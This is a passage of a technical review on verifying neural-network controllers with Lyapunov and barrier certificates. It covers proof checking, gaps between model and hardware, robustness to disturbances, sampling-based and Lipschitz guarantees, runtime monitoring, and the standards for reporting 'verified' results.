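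Some verifiers, including Marabou, can write out a proof that a much smaller program then checks. Suppose the verifier has to show that no numbers satisfy x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 3. It may need a long search to find a contradiction, but the proof it writes out can be short. Adding the first two inequalities gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to repeat the addition, and it can use exact fractions. For a proof by branch and bound, the verifier has to supply such a contradiction for every box, and the checker also has to confirm that the boxes cover the whole region. This protects against bugs and rounding errors in the search, but not against a wrong formula, because the checker starts from the same one.

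PGD search can help catch bugs in the verifier because it uses none of the bounding code. If it finds a violating state in a region that the verifier has cleared, the verifier or the translation is wrong. But a search that finds no violations does not rule out a bug.

### A machine that differs from the model

The model used to verify the pendulum controller of Chang and colleagues puts no limit on the motor's torque. In their appendix, the arm has a mass of 0.15 and a length of 0.5, so mgl, the torque gravity exerts on a horizontal arm, is 0.74. The controller is u = −23.17θ − 6.80θ'. When the arm is at rest one radian from upright, the controller commands about 31 times mgl. In the region of radius 6 where the Lyapunov function V is supposed to be valid, the command reaches almost 200 times mgl. Wherever the command exceeds a real motor's limit, the closed loop differs from the verified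 one and the proof does not apply.

The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously. Near the upright position, friction and the controller together reduce the speed at a rate of about 184 per second. The controller still works if it updates its command every 0.01 seconds. If it updates every 0.02 seconds, it overshoots, and a small error in speed changes sign and grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each command. The arm then cannot stay upright, although the continuous-time proof still holds. A delay in the sensor or the motor can have a similar effect.

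A discrete-time proof can certify an unstable system if its model of a time step is too crude. Take the unstable system x' = x + u with the controller u = −4.5x, updated every 0.5 seconds and held constant between updates. The Euler model x⁺ = x + 0.5(x + u) gives x⁺ = −0.75x, so V = x² falls at every step. But the Euler model treats x' as constant during each step, when it actually changes with x. Solving the equation exactly gives x⁺ ≈ −1.27x, so the real system diverges.

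Neither PGD search nor a trajectory check can detect any of these errors if it uses the verifier's equations. But a simulator can easily include a torque limit, a delay or a finer time step, which a verifier may not be able to handle. In all three examples, a few runs with a better model would have revealed the error. This only works for differences between the model and the hardware that somebody thinks to include, and the rest show up when the controller runs on the hardware.

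A model may also be a neural network that approximates the equations or learns them from data. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) trains and verifies a pendulum controller on a network model, then simulates the controller with the original equations. The pendulum still swings up and stays upright, and the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout the plotted runs. This is good evidence that the approximation error is harmless along those trajectories, but the proof covers only the network model.

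To extend the proof to the real system, one can ask for a faster decrease. Lu and colleagues describe a condition of the form V' < −b, with

b ≥ M(Kδ + ε + K̂δ).

Here M bounds the length of the gradient of V, δ is the distance between sampled states, and ε is the model's largest error at the samples. K and K̂ bound how fast the true and learned equations change from one state to another. Between samples, the true equations can change by up to Kδ and the learned ones by up to K̂δ, so the total error is at most the sum in brackets. With M = 2, K = K̂ = 5, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, b is 0.24. V cannot fall at this rate near the target, so the proof again has to leave out a neighbourhood of the target. A sample spacing of 0.01 is realistic for two state variables but not for six. Lu and colleagues note that choosing b requires prior knowledge of the system. K is a property of the true equations,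 which are unknown if the model comes from data.

### Certificates that allow for disturbance

A robust certificate treats everything that the model leaves out as a disturbance of limited size and requires V to fall whatever the disturbance does. In continuous time, let the closed loop be x' = f(x, u(x)) + w, where w can be any vector no longer than r. The worst w points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the condition becomes

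∇V · f(x, u(x)) + r|∇V| < 0.

If r is constant, this condition fails near the target. For x' = −x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and V = x², the left side is at most −2x² + 0.2|x|, which is negative only for |x| > 0.1. Within that distance, a steady push can hold the state away from the target, so no analysis could prove that this closed loop converges to it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* lets the limit depend on the state. If |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, for example, the left side is at most −x², and the state converges to the target. This suits errors that vanish at the target, such as those from a slightly wrong friction coefficient, but not disturbances that persist there, such as wind.

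*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) studies discrete-time controllers that must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. Outside the goal, the certificate V must fall by at least ε at each step, even if a disturbance shifts each variable of the next state by up to δ. The proof covers the state only until it reaches the goal, so it does not show that the state stays there.

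A stability proof that ignores disturbances can still imply some robustness to them. Let Λ be a Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function V, so that V differs between two states by at most Λ times the distance between them. Suppose V falls by at least ε in a step without a disturbance, and a disturbance shifts the next state by at most δ. V then falls by at least ε − Λδ, so it still decreases if δ is below ε/Λ. For the same ε, a V with a smaller Λ therefore tolerates larger disturbances.

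Wang and colleagues compare ordinary training with three robust methods. The first limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, the second adds Λδ to the required decrease, and the third, adversarial training, uses PGD to find the disturbance that raises V most and trains against it. Wang and colleagues then use the verifier Marabou to determine the largest δ for which the condition holds. They also simulate each pendulum controller from 10,000 starting states, once with disturbances that PGD chooses at each step to maximize V and once with random disturbances. The table gives the proved δ and the share of runs that reached the goal safely within 200 steps.

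| Training | Proved δ | PGD, 0.005 | PGD, 0.008 | PGD, 0.01 | Random, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 72% | 41% | 39% | 100% |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0033 | 78% | 68% | 69% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |

The last column shows that testing with random noise can be misleading. The ordinary controller survived random disturbances of up to 0.05 in every run, but failed in 28 per cent of runs under disturbances a tenth as large chosen by PGD. Random disturbances largely cancel because they push in different directions, while the chosen ones add up. A steady wind or a wrongly modelled weight acts more like the chosen disturbances, because it always pushes the same way. A trajectory check with random noise would therefore have passed a controller that might fail under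 a modest constant error.

No controller failed in any test at or below its proved δ. The proved values are much larger than those derived from the Lipschitz constant Λ alone. In the best pendulum result, Λ is at most 3 for ordinary distances, or about 4.2 if the disturbance can shift both variables at once. With the ε of 0.005 used in training, the Lipschitz formula guarantees a δ of about 0.0012, a seventh of what Marabou proved. The formula assumes that V is as steep as possible everywhere and falls as slowly as the condition allows, while Marabou checks the actual values.

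On a second task, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, limiting the Lipschitz constant raised the proved δ from 0.0094 to 0.0172. The robustness gained from adversarial training on this task did not carry over to disturbances larger than those used in training. With disturbances of 0.05, five times the training size, only 17 per cent of runs succeeded after adversarial training, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training and 83 per cent with a limited Lipschitz constant.

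To apply such a result, one must convert the expected errors into δ. Suppose a pendulum's time step is 0.05 seconds, its speed is at most 5 radians per second, and the model's friction coefficient, divided by ml², is wrong by 0.03 per second. The next speed is then off by at most 0.05 × 0.03 × 5 = 0.0075. A proof for δ = 0.0084 covers this error, but would not cover twice the error in friction. Wang and colleagues name sensor errors and deviations in the controller's output as limitations of their method. One could also convert these into δ by bounding how far they shift the next state, but if the controller reacts strongly to small changes, a small sensor error produces a large δ.

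Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, prove a property called dissipativity, which limits the effect of a disturbance according to its size. For x' = −x + w and V = x²,

V' = −2x² + 2xw ≤ w² − x²,

because 2xw is at most x² + w². Adding this up over time shows that the total of x² cannot exceed the total of w² plus the initial value of V. A brief gust therefore causes only a limited total error, and one does not have to fix its maximum strength in advance, as long as the state stays in the region where the inequality holds. Junnarkar and colleagues train with counterexamples and verify the result with α,β-CROWN. Their certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those of a classical method based on matrix inequalities.

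Guarantees against disturbances are easier to obtain if they require only that the state stay within a set, rather than converge. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan train controllers for which a set with flat faces is forward invariant under disturbance. For x' = −x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is such a set, because the state decreases at a rate of at least 0.1 at the upper end and increases at least that fast at the lower end. In higher dimensions, they construct a larger system that tracks all the faces at once, and they need to check the signs of its derivatives at only one point. Because the method doesn't split the state space into boxes, it scales to systems with more than 50 state variables.

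## Combining the checks and reporting the results

Li and colleagues check every trained controller with simulated trajectories, then PGD search, then formal verification. This order saves computation because an early failure usually makes the later checks unnecessary. A trajectory that fails to converge or a violating state rules out a proof for that V on that set.

Suppose a team has ten candidate controllers. Simulation takes 5 minutes per candidate and rules out four. PGD search takes 10 minutes for each of the remaining six and rules out three more. A proof takes 21 hours per candidate, as it did for the cartpole. Checking in this order takes about 65 hours, nearly all of it for the three proofs. Attempting all ten proofs could take 210 hours, and seven of the attempts could not succeed.

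The verifier α,β-CROWN follows the same principle within a single run. It starts with a PGD search, then computes bounds in a single pass, then branches. The pass is useful even when it proves nothing, because the branching stage starts from its bounds on the neurons' inputs. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the solver by default stops refining its bounds after 360 seconds. The cartpole proof took 212 times as long, so an "unknown" at the default limit means little for a system of that size.

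### What to repair after a failure

| Result | Look at first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A trajectory from the claimed set does not converge | Does it still fail with a smaller time step and a longer run? Is the target an equilibrium? | Retrain the controller, or shrink the set to exclude the starting state |
| PGD finds a violating state, and a trajectory from it fails | The same questions | Treat it as a failure of the controller |
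| PGD finds violating states, but trajectories from them converge | Do the violations lie near a threshold? | If so, move the threshold. If not, keep the controller and retrain V |
| PGD finds nothing, and the verifier returns "unknown" | Does the lower bound keep rising as the boxes shrink? | If so, allow more time or tighten the bounds. If it levels off below zero, search there again |

The repair determines how much of the earlier work can be reused. If the controller changes, the checks have to start again from the first. If only V changes, the old trajectories are still correct, but the set V ≤ c₂ has a new shape, so the runs may no longer cover it evenly. Shrinking the set requires the least new work, because a proof for a band also covers every narrower band within it.

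When a proof over the whole region is infeasible, several weaker guarantees are still stronger than a test that finds no failures.

### Grids of samples with a Lipschitz bound

Let F(x) = V(x⁺) − V(x), which has to be negative, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of F. Choose grid points so that every state in the region is within a distance τ of one of them, and suppose that F < −Lτ at every grid point. For any state x with nearest grid point p,

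F(x) ≤ F(p) + L|x − p| < −Lτ + Lτ = 0.

So finitely many evaluations prove the condition everywhere, provided that V falls by more than the margin Lτ at each grid point.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, applied this check to a neural-network V, following a 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues. They tested it only on a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a linear controller. They checked the grid points in order of increasing V, so the first failure gives the threshold of the certified set. After training, this set covered most of the true region of attraction.

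The method does not scale to many state variables. In a box that is 2 wide along each of n axes, k evenly spaced points per axis give τ = √n/k, half the diagonal of a grid cell. With two state variables and 20 points per axis, the grid has 400 points and the margin Lτ is 0.07L. With twelve state variables, the same spacing needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ points, which would take 47 days to check at a billion points per second, and the margin rises to 0.17L. Keeping the margin at 0.07L would require 49 points per axis and about 6,000 years at the same speed.

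The value used for the Lipschitz constant L is often far too large. For x⁺ = 0.9x and V = |x|, F is −0.1|x|, and its true Lipschitz constant is 0.1. The usual formula, L_V(1 + L_f), uses the constants of V and the closed loop and gives 1.9. A grid point then passes only if it is more than 19τ from the target. On [−1, 1] with 20 points, 19τ is 0.95 and no point passes, although V decreases at every state except the target. Points close to the target fail with any positive L, because F goes to 0 there while the margin Lτ stays fixed.

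Work from 2026 deals with the Lipschitz constant in different ways. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* builds it into the networks, for instance by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value so that no layer can stretch distances. The constant is then known before training starts. Limiting the constant of V loses nothing in principle, because a Lyapunov function multiplied by a small positive number is still a Lyapunov function. But the decrease in V shrinks by the same factor, so scaling alone does not make the grid check easier to pass.

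*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), a study of railway power supplies, instead uses an estimated constant. If the estimate is too low, the check is only a test, not a proof. The paper also applies the formula L_V(1 + L_f) to V', the Lie derivative of V in continuous time. The formula is right for the change in V over one time step, but a bound on the slope of V' must also account for how fast the gradient of V changes. For x' = −x and the earlier example V = x² + 0.001 sin(1000x) on [−1, 1], the formula gives 6, while the slope of V' reaches about 1,000.

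Niloy and colleagues use a grid without a margin. Their claimed set for the drone contains the states at which V is at most 1 for every permitted outside force, and they evaluate V at 27 forces, three values per axis. They argue that this resolution is sufficient because V is Lipschitz in the force, but that justifies the resolution only if the Lipschitz constant is known. If the three values are −2, 0 and 2 newtons, some forces are 1.7 newtons from the nearest grid point, and even a constant of 0.1 per newton would require a margin of 0.17.

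### Bounds on the share of bad states

Random sampling can show, with confidence 1 − β, that a condition fails on at most a share ε of the states, as measured by the sampling distribution. Statisticians call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. If V is fixed before sampling, ln(1/β)/ε random states without a violation are enough. With β = 5 per cent, this gives the earlier bound of 3/N on ε.

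Fitting V to the samples requires more of them, because V may satisfy the condition at the sampled states and fail between them. Scenario optimisation accounts for this. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) apply it to systems with random disturbances, where the certificate limits the probability of entering an unsafe region before reaching the goal. They use it to train only the last layer of the network. The certificate is linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can enforce its conditions at a very large number of sampled states. By a standard result of scenario theory, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) samples are sufficient for d fitted weights. With ε = 0.001, β = one in a million and d = 100, that is about 228,000 samples, against 13,800 for a fixed V. The method worked with at least ten state variables. Kong and colleagues also tried training on guaranteed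 bounds, which reached its limit at about five.

Lowering c₂ to exclude failed trajectories also fits a certificate to data, with c₂ as the only fitted number. Suppose that some of a million random runs from the set fail, and a team lowers c₂ to just below the smallest V at which a failed run started. Without any new runs, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failing states left in the new set make up less than 3 in a million of the original set, the same bound as if no run had failed. If the new set has half the volume of the original, the bound is 6 in a million of the new set.

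Conformal prediction bounds the size of the violation. If we draw 999 fresh states, compute V' at each, and let q be the tenth-largest value, then a new random state has V' ≤ q with probability at least 99 per cent, averaged over the possible draws. If q is −0.02, V probably falls at nearly all states. If q is 0.01, the condition fails at some of the sampled states, and we can require an extra margin during training to compensate. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) chooses such a margin for a neural barrier function, which is a certificate that a system stays in a safe set, and states a confidence level for its version of the bound. If q is the largest value instead of the tenth-largest, the calculation is the same as for a clean sample. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) studies the connections between the two approaches in general.

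A large share of trajectories can fail even when the share of states that violate the decrease condition is small. The system x' = −x(x − 0.5)² has an unwanted equilibrium at 0.5. With V = x², V' is negative on [−1, 1] except at 0 and 0.5, so the share of violating states is zero. But every trajectory that starts above 0.5 converges to 0.5, so a quarter of the starting states fail. Evaluating V' at random states would not reveal this, however many were sampled, but a few dozen simulated trajectories would. A PAC statement therefore has to specify whether it bounds the share of violating states or the share of failing trajectories.

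One way to bring a PAC bound closer to a proof is to make ε so small that the violating states cannot fill even a small ball, then add a Lipschitz margin for the ball's radius. In a twelve-dimensional box with sides of length 2, a ball of radius 0.1 fills about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the volume. Ruling out a ball of violating states this size takes roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ samples, more than a grid with 20 points per axis would need, and the result still holds only with 95 per cent confidence. Kong and colleagues note that the number of samples some methods need grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

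### Monitoring while the system runs

A monitor checks the certificate only along the trajectory the machine follows. In discrete time, it computes V at each measured state and raises an alarm if V(x⁺) > (1 − κ)V(x). If there has been no alarm, V has shrunk by at least the required factor at every step so far, whether or not the condition holds elsewhere. Because the monitor uses measurements, it can also detect a worn motor or an incorrect mass in the model, which a proof about the model cannot.

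*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors the controller and its certificate together and then repairs both networks. However, monitoring V can raise false alarms. In the linear example with V = x₁² + x₂², the alarm would go off at (1, 1) although the state converges. Sensor noise also causes false alarms. With V = x², a true state of 0.1 and a sensor error of up to 0.01, the measured V can be anywhere from 0.0081 to 0.0121, which is enough to hide a 10 per cent decrease.

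An alarm after V has risen may also come too late, so the monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks states in advance. It computes a region that contains every state the system can reach within a short time, then formally verifies the certificate on that region, without needing access to the controller. These regions can be tiny. If no variable changes by more than 1 per second, the state stays within a box 0.2 wide for the next 0.1 seconds. In a twelve-dimensional region that is 2 wide along each axis, that box is a trillionth of the volume. A proof for the box may be feasible when a proof for the whole region is not, but it has to finish before the 0.1 seconds are over, and the system needs a fallback if it fails, such as the verified backup controller that takes over in the Simplex architecture.

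### One success rate, three standards

The main results table of Li and colleagues gives their method a success rate of 100 per cent on every system. Asterisks and a caption explain that the figure does not always mean the same thing:

| Systems | State variables | Reported success | What a success means | Mean volume of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | 2 | 100% | Proof | 57.6 to 2,946.5 |
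| Cartpole | 4 | 100% | Proof | 306.1 |
| PVTOL, drone in a vertical plane, ducted fan | 6 | 100%* | PGD found no violating state | 19,100 to 6.64 million |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 100%** | Sampled trajectories converged | 1.17 billion |

The asterisks label the results honestly, but they are easily lost when someone quotes a number. The paper's abstract states that the regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The upper figure is for the drone in a vertical plane, and is the ratio of a region that passed a PGD search to one that a verifier had proved. Where both regions have a proof, the largest ratio is 330, for the cartpole. The smallest is 2.3, for the double integrator, so the abstract's lower figure of 5 does not match the table.

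Much of the factor of 150,000 comes from the size of the training box. The earlier methods searched for the drone's region in a fixed box with a volume of about 2,700. Even if they had certified all of it, the region of Li and colleagues would still be some 2,400 times larger. That difference comes from the newer method's ability to enlarge its own box, rather than from how well it certifies a given box. Readers may see this as an unfair comparison or as the method's main advantage. In six dimensions, a factor of 150,000 is only about a factor of 7 along each axis.

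The new method works in continuous time, but Li and colleagues compared it with discrete-time baselines because the two continuous-time methods they considered had the misplaced equilibria described earlier. A proof in discrete time does not imply one in continuous time, or vice versa, so the volumes come from proofs of slightly different claims.

The averages probably also leave out failed runs, which can make a method that usually fails look good. For the cartpole, certified training succeeded in only one run, and its volume of 0.9266 is reported without a spread, as one would expect if the average covers only successful runs.

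Standards also differ between papers. Niloy and colleagues accept a 1 per cent violation rate in a PGD check, which would count as a failure in this table. They did not attempt a proof because existing verifiers do not directly support a set defined by the largest V over all outside forces.

### What to state with a verdict

Each of these cases became confusing because some detail was missing or easy to overlook. A reader needs the following to interpret "verified" or "100 per cent":

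- The exact condition, with its rate of decrease, its thresholds and the requirement at the walls of the box. A proof on a thin band and a proof on the whole band can both appear as "verified".
- The excluded set, including its size and whether it is a sublevel set of V. A ball around the target can hide a misplaced equilibrium.
- Every tolerance, and the share of violations that still counts as a pass.
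- The attack budget: the number of starts, steps and restarts, the step size, and whether training used the same search. "Strong" is not a budget.
- For simulations, the distribution of starting states and outside signals, the number of runs, their duration, the integrator and its step, and the criterion for convergence.
- The arithmetic of the verifier and of the deployed controller, and whether the verifier rounds its bounds outwards.
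- The model, including its time step, torque limits and delays, and any neural network that stands in for the equations.
- The number of training runs, and whether the averages include the failures.

For the pendulum with torque limited to 1.02 mgl, Li and colleagues publish most of this. They give the thresholds, the size of the excluded set and the box, which in one example extends 27.6 radians and 69.6 radians per second on either side of the target. All five training runs ended in a proof. A reader would still want to know the precision of the arithmetic.

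An equally complete entry for the drone with twelve state variables would list the converged trajectories, the violating states found by longer PGD searches, and the lack of a proof. The paper does not give the value of c₂ for this drone, the length of the runs or the criterion for convergence.
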